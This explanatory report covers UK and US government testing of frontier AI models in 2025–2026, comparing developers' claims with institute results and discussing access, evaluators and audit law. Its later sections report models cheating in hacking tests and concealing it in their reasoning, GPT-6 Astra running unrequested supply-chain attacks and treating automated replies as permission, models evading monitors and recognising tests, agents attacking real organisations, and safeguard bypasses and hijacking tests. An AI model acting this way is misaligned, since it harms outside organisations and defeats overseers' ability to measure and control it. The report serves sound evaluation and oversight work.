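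The UK's AI Security Institute found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. The government's press release for the institute's report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, emphasised a 40-fold improvement. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of another released six months later. That comparison covers only two models and only biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The report itself describes progress as uneven, with some recent systems still open to basic, widely known attacks. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, and the strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much work the company had put into them.

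The findings about what models could do went out of date quickly. In 2025, models still struggled with realistic multi-stage hacking exercises. By May 2026, AISI had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, a task that would usually take a skilled person 20 hours.

AISI warned that it may have underestimated what the models could do, partly because companies often did not let it train them further. It also withheld the names of the models and their developers, since the report was meant to show trends. Readers of the Trends Report therefore could not match any score to a system card or check a particular developer's claims, whereas ALLHAT's readers could compare its results for chlorthalidone and amlodipine with Pfizer's claims.

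## Where government tests and AI developers' claims have differed, 2025–2026

AISI left the names of models out of its Trends Report, but in 2026 both it and CAISI published results for several named models. Readers can compare these results with the developers' claims. The table lists four cases and separates claims about ability (what a model can do) from claims about safety (how it behaves and how well its safeguards work).

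| Model and developer | Tested by | Claims about ability | Claims about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek | CAISI | Disagreed | Not compared |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | CAISI | Agreed in part | Developer published no results |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | AISI and CAISI | Largely agreed | Not compared |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | AISI | Agreed | Disagreed on one important point |

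Four cases are too few to give a rate of disagreement, and the institutes chose which results to publish.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind, or eight

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. CAISI did not need an agreement with DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built the model, to test it. CAISI had tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, and it evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026.

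DeepSeek published V4 Pro's scores on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. CAISI (2026) calculated that these scores put the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's own set of benchmarks, V4 Pro performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas. Two were held-out benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. CAISI built one of these, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The other was a private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, although a few outside organisations may have seen that part.

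| Benchmark | Area | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
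| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined score | All five | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but 14 to 17 percentage points lower on the hacking test and the two held-out benchmarks.

DeepSeek's own numbers appear accurate. CAISI repeated the company's test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got the same result. Most of the disagreement came from the choice of tests, much as the choice of doses could determine the result of a statin trial.

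The gap may exist because V4 Pro saw some of the public questions, or similar ones, during training, which would raise its public scores but not its held-out scores. However, CAISI drew its hacking benchmark from a public website, and V4 Pro trailed there too, so training on the questions is probably not the whole explanation. The model may be weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions.

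### How test scores become months

CAISI combined the results with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students and exam questions on one scale. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model's chance of succeeding at a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and it is 50% when the two are equal. The table gives an invented example with two models and two kinds of task.

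| Invented model | Easy task (δ = −1) | Hard task (δ = 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 0) | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| Model B (θ = 1) | 88% | 50% | 69% |

The odds of solving a task are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Model B's odds are 2.7 times Model A's on both the easy task (7.4 against 2.7) and the hard one (1.0 against 0.37). In this method, the ratio between two models' odds is the same on every task.

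CAISI uses a computer to find the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit which tasks each model solved and failed. If other models' results put the difficulty of 100 tasks at 1, a model that solves 50 of them gets an ability of 1, and a model that solves 73 gets an ability of 2. Because the method accounts for difficulty, a model's estimated ability does not fall because it took harder tests than its rivals. CAISI fitted 35 models and 16 benchmarks at once, including older benchmarks that it had used for earlier models.

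CAISI then scales the scores so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, and every 200 points by about three. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800, so Opus 4.6 has about three times the odds of solving a task.

CAISI converts score gaps into months by plotting each model's score against its release date. It draws a straight trend line through the leading American models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier American model, and another through the leading Chinese ones. It fits each line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines.

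Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the American line was at 500 points in January 2025 and rises by 30 points a month. A Chinese model comes out in September 2026 with 860 points. The American line reached 860 in January 2026, so the Chinese model is eight months behind. If the model had scored 1,040 points on its developer's favourite benchmarks, it would be two months behind, because the line reached 1,040 in July 2026.

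At this example's invented rate of 30 points per month, the difference between a two-month and an eight-month lag is 180 points. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points, so chance in the test results would add or remove about a month. That interval does not account for the choice of benchmarks, which was the main source of the disagreement with DeepSeek.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

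One objection is that PortBench is private, so outsiders cannot check its tasks for mistakes or for features that happen to suit American models. When CAISI published the result, it had promised a detailed description but not yet released one. Another objection is that CAISI's official duties give it a reason to judge Chinese models harshly. A finding that China's best model was eight months behind suited its parent, the Department of Commerce.

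CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance instead of choosing them by their results. A held-out benchmark also has to be private, since a developer could train on a published one. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles came from outside the government and showed as large a gap as PortBench did. CAISI also ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends, which is equivalent to giving a rival's drug at the right dose.

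CAISI also published findings in DeepSeek's favour. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested. V4 Pro also cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

These are good answers, but readers have to take CAISI's word that it fixed the set beforehand, whereas drug researchers register their trials publicly. In one chart, CAISI also set DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside only those of its own on which V4 Pro lagged, though the full table of all nine is on the same page.

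The combined score is hard to reconcile with that table. Opus 4.6 has about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a task under the combined score, but at most about twice its odds on any single benchmark. Averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks such ratios. In the invented example, Model B's odds are 2.7 times Model A's on each task but only 2.2 times on the averages. This may not explain the whole difference, and CAISI said it would publish a fuller account of the method.

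The weighting is also debatable. CAISI weighted the five areas equally, so mathematics counts for a fifth of the result, but the mathematics tests do little to distinguish the models because all of them scored 90% or more. Abstract reasoning also counts for a fifth and was measured with a single benchmark.

CAISI also capped the text a model could read and write per task at the equivalent of 1 million tokens (short pieces of text) on PortBench and the hacking test. AISI reported in 2026 that raising such caps changes the abilities testers measure and how fast the leading models seem to improve, so CAISI might have found a different lag with a different cap.

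The British institute's tests partly support CAISI's findings. In July 2026, AISI found that V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models (those not available for download) released four to seven months earlier. Hacking is one of the five areas CAISI tested, so the two institutes' figures need not match, but both found a longer lag than DeepSeek's scores implied. The same month, the institutes jointly tested a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking.

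### GLM-5.2: a claim about coding, and no claims about safety

Beijing-based Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Three weeks later, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares CAISI's results with Z.ai's in each area.

| Area | What Z.ai reported | What CAISI found |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | The strongest open-source model, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when using a similar number of tokens | Probably the strongest open-weight model, but well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench |
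| Hacking ability | No results | Similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months old |
| Resistance to hijacking | No results | Better than other open-weight models, worse than American closed ones |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | No results | Mixed for hacking, weaker than American models for biology |

The institute and the company agreed on GLM-5.2's coding rank among open-weight models but disagreed on how close it came to the leading American models. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the test cases and Opus 4.8 passed 61%, a gap too large to be chance. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%.

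GLM-5.2 did no better on PortBench than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which passed 44%. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models at coding, but partly because CAISI counted hacking tasks as coding. GLM-5.2's developer had claimed this lead only at similar token use. CAISI gave every model the same token cap, but a model can stop well before reaching it, so the two comparisons were not quite the same.

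CAISI again took steps to treat the Chinese model fairly. It reproduced two of Z.ai's own results, and on the mathematics tests it used the instructions Z.ai recommends. Without those instructions, the mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower.

Overall, GLM-5.2 performed like GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. This does not show that the Chinese lag had shrunk from eight months to six, because CAISI had changed its benchmarks since May, dropping ARC-AGI-2 and adding ExploitBench, a public hacking test.

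Z.ai had published no results on security or safeguards, so CAISI had no claims to check. CAISI tested whether an attacker could hijack GLM-5.2, working as an assistant, by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries or documents it read. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 also withstood custom attacks for longer than the other open-weight models did. An institute biased against Chinese models might have been reluctant to publish that finding.

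GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It turned down most requests with a plainly criminal purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software with no stated bad purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models, and in more detail. CAISI added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its refusals altogether, so the test results show only the minimum that a determined person could get.

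Without the government's tests, a customer choosing GLM-5.2 would have had the company's coding scores but no safety figures. A government test cannot contradict results that a company has not published, so counting disagreements understates the value of independent testing.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a dangerous ability confirmed

Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview, the model's skill at hacking, was also good publicity, so an outside check was useful.

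AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found steady improvement on short hacking challenges and a large improvement on long simulated attacks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. So AISI agreed with Anthropic that the model was unusually good at hacking. But the test does not show whether withholding the model was necessary, because success against a weak network is little evidence of success against well-defended ones.

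Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's long simulations, and OpenAI released the model to the public with safeguards. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in about six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, but said it could not confirm the figures. Even if they are right, chance could easily produce that difference with only ten attempts each.

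CAISI's figures also put Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 closer together than Anthropic's caution might suggest. Its GLM-5.2 report included results for both, with the companies' external safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview was well ahead on ExploitBench (57% to 41%), but GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on CTF-Archive-Diamond (71% to 66%), a gap within the margin of error. Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview's ability, but OpenAI was soon selling a model that came close to it on some tests.

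### GPT-6 Astra and the December 2026 test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

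On 1 December AISI published the results of a test close to that definition. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on digital security, helped review the network's defences. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers had not planted a way in, and the aim was to see whether models could find their own.

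AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled and no internet access. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, failed every time.

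GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The Jakarta Post's figure of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra was for its fastest run.

AISI judged that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, according to CursDeGuvernare's Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. The perfect records are less conclusive than they look, because 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. But both models did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI had not previously seen models devise and test their own ideas in this way.

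The test was also flawed because a setup error gave the models more initial access to the internal network than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The result is therefore stronger evidence of what Astra can do once partly inside a network than of its ability to break in from outside. AISI said the next version would test both starting positions.

Other conditions made the attack easier than a real one. Automated defences were running, but no security staff were watching for intruders or responding to them. The network was small and did not use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. However, AISI gave the models no human help and thought better software around them or a larger budget might improve the results.

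AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is fair for the models' general problem-solving, but not for attacks that start from outside, where the setup error may have inflated the models' results.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, was more cautious. He said that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks without human help, but that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

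AISI published support for OpenAI's claim three months after OpenAI made it, and Astra was on sale throughout. That is quick compared with ALLHAT, which reported its main results after eight years, but a newer version of Astra already existed when AISI's results came out.

### Models that cheat in tests

A high score does not prove an ability if the model got it by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined how often this happens in its hacking tests. In these tests, a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of letters and numbers, and rules limit what it may attack. AISI counted as cheating any shortcut to the goal that went outside the task's scope or broke its rules. It did not use the word to imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

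The study covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 475 test runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). AISI used another AI model to read the record of each run and flag attempts to cheat. It checked this monitor against examples that people had identified, but the monitor may have missed some attempts, so the rates are minimums.

All five models tried to cheat in some runs. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview, or about 67 and 37 runs out of 475. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a company trains its model, not only on the model's capability.

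In one run, a mistake by AISI had made the task impossible. The model persisted, running code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Asking the models about their actions did not reliably reveal cheating. When AISI did so, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, which may have been a real misunderstanding. The reasoning that models write down as they work did not reliably reveal the cheating either. It often did not mention the forbidden action, and in some cases a model considered whether the action was cheating and then went ahead.

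Cheating matters for developers' claims because a tester who does not look for it will count a successful cheat as a success and overstate the model's ability. AISI reviews the records of its published ability tests by hand, and said that, as far as it knew, no model had obtained a result by cheating undetected. It noted that cheating had significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and warned that fast release schedules could leave outside testers too little time for such checks.

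AISI's and OpenAI's findings agree on one point. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI had little commercial reason to publicise this, which makes the finding more credible.

### Whether Astra stays within its limits

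OpenAI also said in the system card that Astra was "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to act as its developer and users intend. The company found that Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its assigned scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

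AISI got a different result in the one setting it examined. During the summer, AI models taking part in hacking tests had attacked real organisations outside those tests, in one case during a test by AISI itself. Before Astra's release, AISI checked whether Astra would do the same. It published the results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI asked the models only to complete a hacking test, and used another AI model to simulate everything they encountered, so no real system was at risk. It also switched off the separate filters (classifiers) that OpenAI uses to block harmful hacking.

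GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which tampers with software other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then changed the instructions to state explicitly that the test covered only the local systems it listed. Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

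Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's findings and AISI's can both be accurate, because they cover different situations. Astra might misbehave less than Sol across ordinary programming work but more during hacking tests, just as a drug can cause fewer side effects overall but more of one dangerous kind. However, OpenAI's statement about staying within scope was general, and AISI found an important setting where it did not hold.

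OpenAI's claim was about the model's own conduct, which AISI could not have measured with OpenAI's classifiers on. As AISI acknowledged, those classifiers would normally block such attacks, which is relevant to the risk for the public.

AISI's measure also has a weakness. It counts completed attacks, so it mixes a model's willingness to attack with its ability to succeed. A less able model might try as often and fail. But Astra also engaged in other forbidden activity during the simulations more often than the older models, which suggests that ability is not the whole explanation.

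The institute thought its main limitation was that a model may detect signs of a simulation and act differently. Astra might have attacked because it had identified the setting as a simulation. Given the earlier incidents and its reading of the records, AISI thought the model might also attempt such attacks outside one.

OpenAI had qualified its claim before AISI published. On 9 September it added a statement to the system card that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in every setting. It listed as a limitation that the model sometimes recognises when it is being tested.

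### How many runs a comparison needs

The gap between 29.2% and 6.3% is large, but it could be due to chance if there were few runs. With ten runs per model, those rates would produce about three attacks by Astra and one or none by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The number of runs per model that gives a comparison 80% power at the usual 5% threshold is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

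Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 0.292 and 0.063, the average is 0.1775, and the two terms in the brackets are about 1.06 and 0.43. The square of their sum is about 2.23. Dividing this by the squared difference between the rates, 0.0524, gives 42.5, so each model needs about 43 runs.

Comparing models on rarer behaviour takes many more runs. Distinguishing GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% rate from a true rate of zero takes about 120 runs per model. If one model misbehaved in 1% of tasks and another in 0.5% (rates invented for illustration), showing the difference would take about 4,700 runs of each. OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 tasks was therefore much better suited to finding small differences in everyday behaviour than a test like AISI's, which looks for serious misbehaviour in situations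 likely to provoke it.

A government tester can do 43 runs far more easily than a drug researcher can recruit thousands of patients. But running one scenario repeatedly is like testing one patient repeatedly. It shows how often the model misbehaves in that scenario but little about how it would behave in others, so testers need many different scenarios as well as many runs.

AISI based its scenarios on past incidents. It thought testers could scale up this method substantially, but said that finding kinds of misbehaviour not seen in earlier models was "an urgent and open technical question".

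## Access to models and freedom to publish, August–December 2026

AISI could test GPT-6 Astra before its release only because OpenAI handed over the model and let the institute switch off the filters that block harmful hacking. AISI has no legal power to demand either, and only new legislation could give it that power (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The US government interrupted this access in the autumn of 2026.

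### Washington asks to go first

By May 2026 CAISI, the American institute, had agreements with five developers, after Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. It had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The new agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and the public may never see the results.

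In June an executive order set up a voluntary preview of the most advanced models for the US government, before any other "trusted partner" could see them. A classified threshold determines which models it covers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. According to the University of Surrey, Anthropic disabled the models because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. A minister told the House of Lords that month that AISI had tested Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's leading models, before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

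On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* repeats an unnamed senior official's explanation that the developers were American and that the government wanted to secure US systems before its partners received the models.

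Anthropic appears to have complied. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the company did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations, and did not explain the decision to the institute. When it announced the model, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad (enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story).

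OpenAI's response is less clear. It let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on 3 September. On 22 September it launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the same day that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test the new models, but he was relying on Politico, and neither company had answered his questions.

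The White House had asked only to review models first, but a long American review could leave others too little time to test a model before its release. AISI's automated tests alone can take two weeks. Once a model is on sale, AISI can use it like any other customer, but it still needs the developer's help to test a version without safeguards.

The public learned of the gap only through a leak and a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to a parliamentary committee. He acknowledged that AISI did not have Anthropic's latest model but said it still tested a range of models that marked large jumps in ability. In January, an MP had asked whether AISI received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*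 (2026)). Under that policy, outsiders cannot normally tell whether a company has refused a test.

Washington dropped the request after 17 days. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access. Narayan, by then AI minister, confirmed this the next day. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

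AISI's work with OpenAI has continued since, and its December results included GPT-6.2 Astra.

### AISI pauses its riskiest tests

AISI also paused its riskiest tests in 2026, after agents it was testing acted on the live internet, outside the environment it had built for them. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools.) It restarted the tests in October.

The people most at risk in a drug trial are patients who agreed to take part, whereas a hacking test can harm an organisation that has never heard of it. Testers can reduce the danger by cutting the model off from the internet, as AISI did in its December test, but the model then lacks the outside tools and information that a real attacker would have. The most informative tests also use the most dangerous version of a model, the one without safeguards.

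A pause also has risks, because developers keep releasing models and some may reach the public without the most important tests. An accident during testing could also give a company a reason to refuse the next request, a serious problem for a tester that depends on goodwill. Accidents can happen in developers' own tests too. In July, during an OpenAI evaluation, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

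### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to what employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Later that month, companies that signed a voluntary accord at the White House also agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Outside testers have usually examined a model's final version shortly before its release, but a company may use the model internally for months before that, and it could do serious damage during that time. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo argues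 that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the incident does support its point.

The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people in a Reuters report (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have company staff watch the evaluators at work, and another would bar evaluators from working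 at two companies at once.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it would remove confidential information but did not want to approve whole reports. It said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

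Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but readers may need the same information to judge a risk. The right to disclose a redaction helps, because readers at least learn that something is missing. A company's right to approve reports is harder to defend, because the company can use it to block findings that contain no trade secrets.

Both companies have since signed up evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

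OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In the commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

In October OpenAI also dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). Whatever the reason, an embedded evaluator needs employees who are willing to talk, and one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to.

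Embedded evaluators can see things that AISI cannot, including internal use and company procedures. But each company chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement, so in one respect their position is weaker than that of AISI, which the British government funds.

### Audits in American law, and the EU's powers

Some American states have begun to write outside checks on AI systems into law. Several of the measures use independent verification organizations, licensed non-government bodies that check the systems against stated requirements. The table draws on *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

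| Measure | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly outside audits of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk, compulsory from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | A state designation for qualified evaluators; developers need not use them |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A voluntary pilot with up to five approved evaluators |
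| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress, July 2026 | Compulsory assessments of very large developers every six months, by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year by evaluators that CAISI licenses; overrides some state laws |

Illinois is the only state in the table that requires developers to undergo an audit. Its auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that approves them. California set up a system for approving evaluators but doesn't require anyone to hire one. A separate California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut encourages companies to get verified by letting them use the result as supporting evidence if they are sued.

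Most of these measures concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill that would let the government act only on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that such thresholds miss more common harms, such as those from using AI to screen job applicants.

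The European Union can already compel developers to give access to their models. Its AI Act allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The office can do this when the developer's own information is not enough to show compliance with the law, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can request access through the model's ordinary interface or by other means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers.

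These powers are for investigating a particular developer, and the Act does not set up routine testing of every model before release. But a developer that sells in Europe cannot simply decline, whereas in Britain it can.

### Who designs the test and who controls the equipment

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of control over a test. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. An evaluator without infrastructure authority can write every question in a test and still be unable to run it. An evaluator has this authority only if a provider cannot withdraw the resources at its own discretion. A research grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, while free computing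 credits from a technology company count as partial control.

Crossing the two kinds of authority gives four situations:

| | Evaluator controls the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator designs the test** | Constrained independence: limited mainly by money and scale | Dependent innovation: cannot run or sustain the test alone |
| **Others design the test** | Execution without design: runs someone else's test | Extractive collaboration: supplies data or labour |

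Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa from 2022 to 2025. They started with more than 200 sources and examined 47 in detail. Three researchers classified each project separately, then agreed on a result. Only two projects reached high independence, and in each the African team held both kinds of authority. One was a study of speech recognition by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors, and a foundation paid for that time. Where a team designed its own test but relied on others to run it, independence was partial at best. For example, the Masakhane research community wrote a benchmark in six African languages but tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, which could end the access.

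Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The pattern comes from 12 cases chosen from public documents, so it is an illustration, not a measured effect.

They then looked for the same split among governments in the three joint tests that an international network of AI safety institutes published in 2024 and 2025. Britain and Singapore helped lead all three and ran models in each. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running models in any of them. In the third test, of agents, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring guides. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers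 were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little say over the scoring. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

By contrast, the EU's AI Office has the legal power to obtain models, but that power does not by itself give an institution tests of its own. The office ran hacking tests in the third exercise but designed none of them.

Adan and colleagues have not yet applied their framework to AISI's work with companies, but it fits that work closely. AISI designs its own tests and has its own staff, money and software. It can repeat a test on an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro at any time, but the developer of an unreleased, closed model can withdraw access. State institutes can therefore test Chinese open-weight models more freely than the leading American models.

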